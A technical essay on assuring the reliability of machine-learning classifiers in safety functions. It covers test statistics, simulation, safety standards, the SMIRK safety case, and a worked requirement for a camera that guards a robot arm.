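A prior of 90% needs a source. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) offers its reliability model as one. The model estimates the probability of misclassifying an input drawn at random from real use.

The model rests on local robustness, which describes whether a classifier keeps its answer when the input changes slightly. Around each labelled image lies a small region of nearly identical images that should all have the same label, provided the region is small enough not to reach images of another class. The assessor samples images inside each region and records the share that the classifier gets wrong. An estimate of the operational profile supplies the share of real use that falls in each region. The result is

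misclassification per input = sum over all regions of (share of use × share wrong)

This has the same form as the sum over situations for the failure rate, with very small regions in place of situations. Many robustness tests check only whether a region contains any misclassified image. Dong and colleagues instead measure the proportion of the region that is misclassified, since every practical application has some acceptable level of risk. They also distinguish their model from tests that search for as many errors as possible. These tests help developers repair a network, but the number of errors they find is not a failure rate.

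Generating variations of labelled scenes allows many tests with few labels. A computer can generate 100,000 variations of each of 10,000 labelled scenes, a billion images in total, and classify them in twelve days at 1,000 images a second. If it classified all of them correctly, the upper bound on the misclassification probability would be 3 × 10⁻⁹ per input.

That bound holds if real images fall inside the regions in the assumed proportions. When a person puts on a different jacket, thousands of pixels change, and the new image falls outside every region around the earlier recordings. If 1% of real images lie outside all regions, the billion tests don't cover them, and the error rate could be as high as 1%. The coupon-collector test for trains is meant to address the same problem and has the same difficulty with rare classes. Dong and colleagues tried their method on simulated underwater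 vehicles, a real ground vehicle and a healthcare application. Their measure is also per input, so using it for a robot arm would still require converting a rate per image into a rate per encounter.

### Assuming a shape for the scores

A classifier's scores contain more information than its yes-or-no answers, because they show how close each case came to an error. If the scores follow a normal distribution, their mean and spread determine the probability of an error, even if errors are too rare to appear in the test.

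Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023) turn this into an upper bound in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*. They estimate the mean and standard deviation of the scores for one class, use confidence intervals to allow for error in both, calculate the share of scores that would fall on the wrong side of the threshold, and add the probability that the intervals miss the true values. With 200 simulated test points, the classifier misclassified 3% and the bound was 7.3%. An ordinary 95% bound for six errors in 200 is lower, at about 5.8%, and needs no assumption about the distribution of scores, so the method has no advantage at this error rate.

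At low miss rates, using the scores greatly reduces the number of encounters needed. If the scores for people lie on average 5.6 standard deviations above the threshold, 10,000 independent encounters are enough to bound the miss probability at 10⁻⁷, compared with 30 million for the zero-failure test.

The assumption that scores are normally distributed now replaces the other 29,990,000 encounters. A sample of 10,000 scores will almost certainly contain none more than 4.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the data cannot confirm the shape of the curve where the errors occur. If one in 100,000 people had very low scores, the sample would have a 90% chance of including none of them, yet they would cause a hundred times as many misses as the bound allows. Even moderate samples can contradict the assumption. When Günther and Liggesmeyer applied their method to breast cancer data, the scores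 for benign cases failed a test for normality, though those for malignant cases passed.

### Generalisation bounds

Learning theory offers guarantees that do not depend on the shape of any distribution. The simplest uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results can stray from its true value. To know a classifier's error rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong, a tester needs

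number of samples = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 10⁻³ and δ = 5%, this is 3.69 / 0.000002, or about 1.8 million independent samples. For ε = 10⁻⁷, it is 1.8 × 10¹⁴.

The zero-failure bound needs only 3,000 samples to show that an error rate is below 10⁻³. Hoeffding's inequality requires many more because it must also hold for classifiers that are wrong half the time, whose measured error rates fluctuate far more. This makes it unsuitable for a very reliable classifier, and Günther and Liggesmeyer note that inequalities of this type can require an infeasible number of tests.

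Generalisation bounds are meant to give a guarantee from the training data, without a separate test. Because the developer picked the network for doing well on these data, the bound has to allow for every network the training could have produced. In the simplest version, the number of possible networks multiplies the 2 inside the logarithm. A small network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so an accuracy of 10⁻³ would take about 10¹³ training samples.

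Newer bounds replace this count with finer measures of complexity. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) proposed that the developer train the network, calculate such a bound, and repeat with more data until the bound is low enough. The developer then uses the bound in the hazard analysis like the failure rate of a hardware part. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledged that bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors. The bounds did rank networks in roughly the right order, which helps a developer choose between candidates but does not produce a PFH.

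All these bounds also require training data and real use to follow the same distribution, but the procedure's repeated rounds add difficult cases on purpose. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge this conflict and suggest restricting the classifier to a defined domain and letting it give no answer outside it, which would mean stopping the robot arm.

### Simulation and importance sampling

A simulator can produce encounters faster than any factory hall, and it can change how often each kind occurs. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations frequent in the test, then corrects for this by multiplying each failure by the ratio of the situation's real frequency to its frequency in the test.

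Suppose people kneeling in front of a similar-looking conveyor make up one in 100,000 encounters, and the classifier misses 1% of them. They contribute 10⁻⁷ to the miss probability. In natural proportions, a tester would need about a billion encounters to see 100 such misses. If half of all simulated people kneel there, 20,000 encounters are enough, which is 50,000 times fewer. Each miss then has a weight of 10⁻⁵ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the estimate is 100 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 20,000, the same 10⁻⁷.

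Feng and colleagues (2023) report savings of this size for whole cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the surrounding simulated traffic to attempt risky manoeuvres at critical moments, then reweighted the results to reflect normal traffic. This reduced the driving needed to estimate crash rates by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000.

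Importance sampling speeds up testing only for failures that the tester knows how to provoke. The other 10,000 simulated people in the example did not kneel. If the classifier missed none of them, the upper bound on the probability of missing such a person is 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 3,000 times the PL d allowance at ten encounters an hour.

With less test time, the result also depends on how often each situation really occurs and how realistic the simulator is, and an error in either changes the result proportionally. If the classifier misses 3% of real kneeling people instead of the simulated 1%, the true contribution of that situation is three times the estimate. Checking this takes relatively few real encounters because misses are common within the difficult group. In 3,000 staged encounters with real kneeling people, a tester should see about 30 misses if the simulator is right and about 90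 if it is wrong by a factor of three. For situations that the classifier almost never misses, the same check would take as many real encounters as the simulation was meant to save.

Salako and Muhammad list a validated simulation model among the usual prerequisites of these methods. Much depends on that validation, because developers can simulate far more miles than they drive. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on public roads by 2020 and simulated over ten billion. The simulated total is 36 times the distance the classical calculation requires for deaths, so if simulated miles counted fully, they could have settled the question of fatal crashes years ago.

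### Near misses and extreme values

Late detections can give early warning of declining performance and also help to estimate the rate of dangerous failures. Engineers can use extreme-value theory to extrapolate from these near misses to actual failures, just as hydrologists use it to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of water levels.

At the robot arm, the software can record how far each person walks into the monitored zone before the classifier recognises them. Suppose a stop comes too late at 1.6 metres. The analyst picks a threshold, say 0.6 metres, and looks only at people who get farther than that. For high thresholds, the theory predicts that, under fairly general conditions, the distance beyond the threshold follows a generalised Pareto distribution, a family of curves with a shape parameter that determines how slowly they fall.

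If 1% of the 87,600 people a year pass the threshold, the analyst has 876 values, and we can assume that they exceed it by 8.7 centimetres on average. The remaining step is to read off the share of people who would exceed it by a full metre:

| Shape parameter | Probability of reaching 1.6 metres unrecognised |
|---|---|
| 0 (exponential tail) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.07 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

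If the shape is zero, the arm just meets PL d. But 876 values determine the shape only to within about ±0.07, so the same year of data is compatible with fourteen times as many misses. Data from a thousand comparable arms would narrow the uncertainty to roughly 12% of the result. A year of data from that fleet could then replace a failure-free test, although the same fleet could complete the test in four months. Unlike the test, the data would provide an estimate of the failure rate and remain usable if a few failures occurred.

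The method assumes that complete misses are the far end of the same distribution as late detections. This is reasonable for a person who walks out of a shadow and is recognised a little late. But people whom the classifier never recognises produce no late detections, so the extrapolation does not account for them.

### What a fleet's mileage establishes

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, accumulate more operating experience than any test programme can. Because this experience comes from real use, the operational profile is correct for the cities and hours in which the cars drive. The mileage supports stronger conclusions about some kinds of crash than about others.

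The 20 million miles that Waymo had driven by 2020 were too few to show whether its cars had a lower death rate than human drivers. Human drivers would average 0.2 deaths over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have had an 80% chance of none. Even over 100 million miles, such a fleet would have about a one in three chance of no deaths.

More frequent types of crash allow a comparison much sooner. Suppose human drivers on the same roads would have 100 injury crashes in 100 million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 20 over the same distance. With 95% confidence, the fleet's true expected number is below about 29, which is at least 71% fewer than for human drivers. The weak point is then the human figure, which has to cover the same streets, times of day and types of crash. Human drivers also do not report every minor collision, whereas a robotaxi records them all.

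Such a result applies to the whole vehicle. Cameras, lidar, radar, maps, route planning and remote staff all contribute to it, as do other road users who brake or step back. If a fleet drives 100 million miles, has to react to one pedestrian per mile and hits none, the probability that a vehicle fails in such an encounter is below 3 × 10⁻⁸. But if only one in 1,000 missed detections by the camera's classifier leads to a collision, because the lidar or the pedestrian prevents the rest, the classifier's probability of missing a pedestrian could be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁵. The same classifier, mounted above a robot arm without the other sensors and facing ten encounters an hour, could exceed the PL d limit by a factor of 300.

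The operator has to learn about the classifier from the logs instead of the crash record. Comparing the classifier's output with the other sensors reveals some missed detections, as with the robot arm. Salako and Muhammad explain that false alarms are harder to identify because braking changes what happens next. A safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to rely on a model to reconstruct what the car would have met if it had kept going.

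Early robotaxi programmes also published how often a human had to take over. The number of takeovers per mile usually falls as developers correct faults. Zhao and colleagues regard extending this curve to a target rate as useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable for a safety claim. A safety claim concerns the failures that remain in the version now on the road, which a curve of past corrections does not describe.

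## What do standards and assessors accept, and how should the requirement be written?

For a machine, an assessor at a testing organisation, such as one of the German TÜV companies, often decides whether to accept the assumptions that replace test hours. The assessor works from the functional safety standards.

These standards barely cover classifiers. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults and does not recommend it for SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, read this entry as applying to control systems that use AI to repair their own faults, which makes them unpredictable, and not to classifiers inside a safety function, which repair nothing. Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024), in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems*, take the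 stricter view that traditional requirements do not permit AI-based algorithms in safety circuits. Schäbe works for TÜV Rheinland and one of Klüver's co-authors for TÜV Nord, so even people at testing organisations disagree. A manufacturer should therefore ask its assessor what they will accept before training a model.

IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, notes that AI methods differ greatly from those the conventional standards recommend, so their safety has to be argued in other ways. Engineers have proposed three approaches: giving the classifier a share of the permitted failure rate, controlling its development and making a safety case for it, and leaving the safety function to a conventional device.

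### A share of the failure budget

Braband, who works for the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe start from the hazard analysis, which treats the control system as a black box. The required SIL is therefore the same whether the system uses relays or a neural network. They regard machine learning as statistics, similar to fitting a line to points. A fitted model makes errors even when the computer works perfectly, so part of the budget for random dangerous failures has to cover these errors.

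Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into two groups by one normally distributed measurement. The assessor estimates the mean and spread of each group from samples, replaces the estimates with their least favourable confidence limits, and calculates the misclassification probability α. The true values may lie outside the limits, so the assessor adds 2γ, where γ is the probability that a limit is wrong. SIL 1 allows a failure probability of 0.1 per demand. Braband and Schäbe give half to the hardware and half to the algorithm:

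0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

This budget is per demand, but the robot arm needs a budget per hour. Half of the PL d limit is 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per encounter at ten encounters an hour. γ then has to be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the normal distribution has to hold for errors as rare as one in twenty million. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the true model is known. They add that it is hard to collect enough operating experience, so the assessor has to examine the model itself, which is harder for more flexible models.

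*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) attempts to give an hourly figure. Two cameras film a person near a robot, one network locates the person's joints, and another predicts where the joints will be until the robot could stop. The software draws a sphere around each predicted position. Using a method called conformal prediction, it compares earlier predictions with the true positions and picks a sphere size that would have contained nearly all the true positions. The robot continues only if no part of the person's body could touch it before it stops.

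Thumm and colleagues report at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour with 99.999% confidence, just below the PL d limit. They describe this as necessary but not sufficient for PL d. The figure leaves only 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for hardware failures, and it applies to a test distribution in which the person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If failures grow in proportion to that time, 2.5 minutes an hour would exceed the limit, and a full hour would give about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is only PL a.

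The guarantee also requires new scenes to come from the same mix as the calibration data. A monitor looks for unfamiliar poses and replaces them with earlier predictions. The method assumes that one person is present throughout and defers arrivals and departures to future work, but the main task of the camera above the robot arm is to detect arrivals.

A rate calculated in this way can be added to the contactor's. This is risky because the calculated rate looks as trustworthy as the contactor's but depends on a distribution that nobody has checked in the range where the errors occur.

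### A controlled lifecycle and a safety case

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), relies on the development process and a written argument. According to the specification, the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, to prescribe in detail what makes the remaining risk acceptably low. The developer instead writes an assurance argument for the particular project, which many engineers call a safety case. This is a structured case, backed by evidence, that the AI is safe enough in its vehicle.

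The specification extends ISO 26262, which covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency occurs when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. ISO 21448 therefore covers a missed detection, such as a camera overlooking a pedestrian at dusk, even though no part has failed.

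*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how engineers break down the vehicle's safety requirements and allocate some of them to the AI system. If the AI system cannot meet its requirements, they revise the safety concept of the whole vehicle. According to its contents list, ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the data set life cycle, testing, measures during operation and approval after retraining. The list includes a section on the role of quantitative targets, so an assurance argument may include a failure rate.

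Several other documents take a similar approach:

- ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report for all industries, appeared as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It sorts AI technology into classes by how far existing safety standards can apply, and by how directly the AI affects safety. Where they cannot apply directly, developers set acceptance criteria for three stages: creating the model, validating it and running it.
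- UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. Braband and Schäbe found that its 2019 draft specified what to argue but not how. The draft's preface stated: "Conformance with this standard is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle."
- AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning, asks for specified documents and evidence at each stage, from safety requirements through data and training to independent verification.

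The best argument for this approach is that a careful process can prevent errors that a failure count never reveals. For example, checking the labels against radio tags can identify people whom both the annotator and the classifier missed.

But a developer can follow every step and still not know whether the classifier misses one person in a thousand or one in ten million. Klüver and colleagues built a tool that illustrates this. A developer enters how well a system fulfils each requirement on a list, and a small neural network returns the SIL the system could achieve. The reference values behind this output come from the literature and expert experience, not from failure data. The result is useful for finding gaps before an assessment, but it does not show that the dangerous failure rate is below the limit for that SIL.

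### A conventional monitor

Braband and Schäbe also describe a way to avoid most of this work. A simple conventional system with the required SIL can check every dangerous decision the AI makes and block it where necessary, so that safety depends entirely on the conventional system. ISO/IEC TR 5469 explicitly includes the use of non-AI safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment.

The robot cell in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) works partly this way. An AI model guides the robot, software flags the model's uncertain predictions before they become commands, and the robot's speed is limited for work near people. A safety controller manages the emergency-stop circuit, which can halt all motion whatever the AI does. Because the emergency stop doesn't detect people, somebody or something has to trigger it, and until then the speed limits and marked work zones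 provide most of the protection.

For the robot arm, a laser scanner is the obvious monitor, and it needs no training data. If transport vehicles stay out of the arm's reach, the scanner can take over the whole safety function by stopping the arm whenever anything enters. But if vehicles have to deliver parts within that reach, the system must distinguish them from people. A scanner that measures only distance may not be able to do this, particularly when a person crouches or walks beside a vehicle.

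The conventional device must also be able to stop the machine regardless of the classifier's output. In the pedestrian-braking system SMIRK, described below, a radar first detects an object on a collision course, and the car brakes only if a neural network then classifies the object as a pedestrian. Although the radar is conventional, the network can prevent braking and therefore carries the full safety duty.

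A learned component can cause harm even when a safety analysis assigns it no integrity level. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hands-off driving, where a car steers itself on suitable roads while the driver remains responsible. Because the driver can intervene, the analysis under ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management for unintended activation. But if the perception software misclassifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car needs steering. A separate analysis under ISO 21448 found this potentially unsafe, and Abbaspour and colleagues call for different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is on a permitted road.

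The same can happen at the robot arm. If the camera usually slows the arm before anyone gets close, people learn to expect this and may approach faster. The designer should calculate the scanner's distance for an arm at full speed and a person who isn't paying attention.

A conventional monitor is the strongest of the three options where it can do the job, because engineers can calculate its failure rate from component data. No such monitor exists for recognising a pedestrian ahead of a car. Functions like this need both of the other approaches: a rate to show how good the classifier is, and a process to make the assumptions behind that rate believable.

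### Standards in preparation

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, under the same title as TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The voting and comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains application examples, closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change considerably, so a contract should not yet refer to its clauses.

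The IEC has also been revising IEC 61508. Until a new edition is published, the 2010 edition's entry on fault correction remains an awkward starting point for any discussion with an assessor. The contract should name the edition that applies.

A working group at the DKE, Germany's electrical standards body, divides the subject into the choice of AI method, the training data, and the way the system reaches decisions. Klüver and colleagues expect that rules for particular kinds of neural network will be easier to write than rules for AI in general. Braband and Schäbe likewise recommend restricting the types of model used in critical systems.

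Klüver and colleagues reported in 2024 that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, was considering three application levels for machine learning. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aircraft, set up a joint working group in 2019 to develop a standard for machine learning. Guidance for aircraft does not transfer directly to machinery, because an aircraft in flight cannot stop the way a robot arm can.

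### What a certificate covers

A data sheet may list a camera as meeting PL d without specifying what the level covers. It may apply only to the electronics and their self-tests, or to the detection of any object in a defined space. In either case, the buyer still doesn't know how often the camera's classifier misses a person. To know that, the buyer needs a certificate that covers the recognition of people and states a maximum miss probability and the conditions in which it holds.

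Robots often combine certified and uncertified parts. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports safety tests on service robots for places such as parks and libraries. The test objects represented a standing and a squatting five-year-old child, a hiking pole and the leg of a charcoal grill. Visual detection succeeded in most cases but failed on the grill leg in the park scenario. On the library robot, only the bumper was part of a safety function, and one of the cleaning robots had a certified laser scanner. Visual collision avoidance was useful but uncertified because there was no safety-rated camera.

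*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a similar division. A conventional chain outside the robot, which detects a person, evaluates the signal and commands a stop, reaches PL e. The humanoid's reaction to that command has no PFH and therefore no performance level. A buyer who sees "PL e" on the external chain could wrongly assume that the robot will stop just as reliably.

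Several well-documented learned person detectors are still at the research stage, including the Fraunhofer detector, the gate prototype and SMIRK, which runs only in a simulator. A buyer offered a certified learned detector should ask for the report supporting the certificate. The report should specify the safety function from sensor to stop, the operating conditions and the test persons or dummies, and state whether the assessment covered the trained network.

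Liability also discourages publication. SMIRK's developers found industrial partners highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest they were responsible for the system. The developers removed most of the information about who had contributed what and added disclaimers.

### How SMIRK words its requirements

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, built with AMLAS and ISO 21448. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that do not resemble the training data, such as traffic cones, so that the car does not brake for them. The safety case treats both missed pedestrians and braking without cause as hazards. A missed pedestrian may die, but the driver can still brake, while the driver can do almost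 nothing if the car brakes suddenly without cause.

Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on images they had kept separate:

| Requirement | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise at least 93% within 80 metres | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres | 0.21% | 0.015% |
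| In 99% of sequences of five images, miss no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once | 0.13% of sequences fail | 2.3% of sequences fail |

Two further requirements, for the accuracy of the pedestrian's position and for computing speed, were easily met.

The testers concluded that the system met every requirement, but they applied a limit of 3% to the sequences, and the requirement as written permits only 1%. Neither version passes at 1%, because the network alone produces too many false positives and adding the anomaly detector causes too many sequences to fail.

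The first row has another ambiguity. The testers divided the recognised pedestrians by all 158,066 images within 80 metres, including several thousand that show no pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only about 96%.

The anomaly detector reduced false positives but increased the number of missed images within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Over 90% of the additional misses involved the only adult man in these test images, a construction worker. Both networks were trained on three figures in casual and business clothes, so the anomaly detector probably classified the work clothes as unfamiliar. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it. If it rejects a real pedestrian before braking starts, the car will not brake for that person, however clearly later images show them.

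The complete system then drove through 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, and again with small random changes, and braked every time. In the unchanged scenarios, it avoided 23 collisions and hit the pedestrian in the other two. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and braking barely slowed the car from 58 km/h, so correct recognition did not prevent the accident. Even if all 50 runs were a random sample of real encounters, the probability of failing to brake could be as high as 6%.

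The scenarios cover only clear daylight on a rural road, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. The requirements state the distance, the error and the sequence length, which is more than is specified for many published detectors. But they omit how often a pedestrian appears on a collision course, so nobody can convert the results into dangerous failures per hour.

### A requirement for the robot arm's camera

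*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* observes that developers rarely justify how a requirement for the learned component follows from the safety requirement for the whole system. A requirement for the camera above the robot arm can show this connection. The version below assumes that the camera is solely responsible for the safety function at PL d and that half of the permitted failures are allocated to hardware.

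| Entry | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Limit | At most 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour from misclassification |
| Event counted | An encounter in which the function sends no stop command within one second of a person entering the monitored area, or lets the arm restart while the person is there |
| Dangerous direction | A person is present and the classifier reports nobody or a vehicle |
| Demand rate | Up to ten encounters an hour in daylight, up to two under lamps alone |
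| Limit per condition | Daylight, 300 to 2,000 lux: miss at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ of encounters. Lamps alone, 150 to 300 lux: at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Any other light: the arm stops |
| False alarms | At most one needless stop per eight-hour shift in each condition, including stops for vehicles |
| Service period | Twenty years, with the limits applying in each year |
| Confidence | 95% in each condition, with the number of permitted misses fixed before the test |
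| Dependence | One encounter is one trial. No multiplying of miss rates across images or sensors without measurements of how often they fail together |
| Drift | A check of the camera's view in every image and a weekly comparison with a laser scanner. After an alarm, or a change of model or camera, the arm runs only behind a closed gate until new evidence shows that it meets the limits |

The requirement limits misclassification specifically because "PL d" alone does not specify whether the classifier may account for the whole allowed failure rate. It defines the event to be counted so that it is clear whether a hundred missed images of one person are a hundred failures or one. The definition also includes the restart, which a developer who measures only arrivals would leave out. A detection after the one-second deadline counts as a miss, and the designer has to calculate that deadline from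 walking speed, the size of the monitored area and the arm's stopping time.

"False classification" could mean either kind of error, so the requirement defines which one is dangerous. It mentions vehicles because a developer might count detecting a crouching person as a success even if the classifier labels the person a vehicle.

Without the demand rate, nobody could tell whether a new walkway past the arm invalidates the approval. The plant can measure the rate before ordering the system. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a camera unit that tracks people in front of a robot cell and distinguishes those heading for it from passers-by. The unit also uses machine learning and may miss the same people as the classifier, so somebody should check its count by hand for a few shifts. Passers-by who come close to the arm also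 count as encounters.

The limit per condition prevents good performance by day from offsetting poor performance at night. Low sun through the windows, which the earlier specification for this hall allowed, is now outside the permitted range because blinds cost far less than thousands of device-years of testing in a condition that occurs in 5% of operating hours. Failures of the sensor that stops the arm in unsuitable light count toward the hardware's share.

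The false-alarm limit rules out a camera that meets every safety figure by constantly stopping the arm. Since the limit includes vehicles, a supplier cannot meet it by testing only on an empty floor.

A service period of twenty years could mean that only the twenty-year average has to meet the limit, so a good first decade could offset a bad second one. Applying the limits in each year rules out this reading. The confidence entry specifies whether "fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁷" refers to the supplier's best estimate or to the upper confidence bound. Fixing the number of permitted misses in advance stops a supplier from extending a failed test until it passes.

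The dependence entry prevents a supplier from turning a miss rate of 25% into one in a million by raising it to the tenth power, as if ten misses were independent. It also prevents the supplier from counting three million images of the same few people as three million independent trials. A better version would state how many different people, clothes and postures the test must include.

Finally, a promise to "monitor performance" leaves unclear who acts on an alarm and what happens to the arm in the meantime. The drift entry includes a safe way for the arm to keep working, because plant staff may ignore an alarm if their only other option is to stop production.

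Demonstrating these limits by testing alone would take six million failure-free hours in each condition. Lamps are the only light source for a quarter of the time, so a thousand arms would need 2.7 years to collect the six million hours in that condition. A plant with a single arm cannot do this, and a supplier with a small fleet can hardly do it before selling the product.

If vehicles can stay out of the arm's reach, a laser scanner at PL d can take over the safety function, provided that the classifier cannot mute it. The camera then only slows the arm early, and if the classifier misses a person, the scanner stops the arm abruptly instead of the person being injured. If the plant accepts one such stop per shift and there are ten encounters an hour, or 80 per eight-hour shift, the classifier may miss 1.25% of them. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 240 independent encounters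 without a miss, which can be collected in three shifts.
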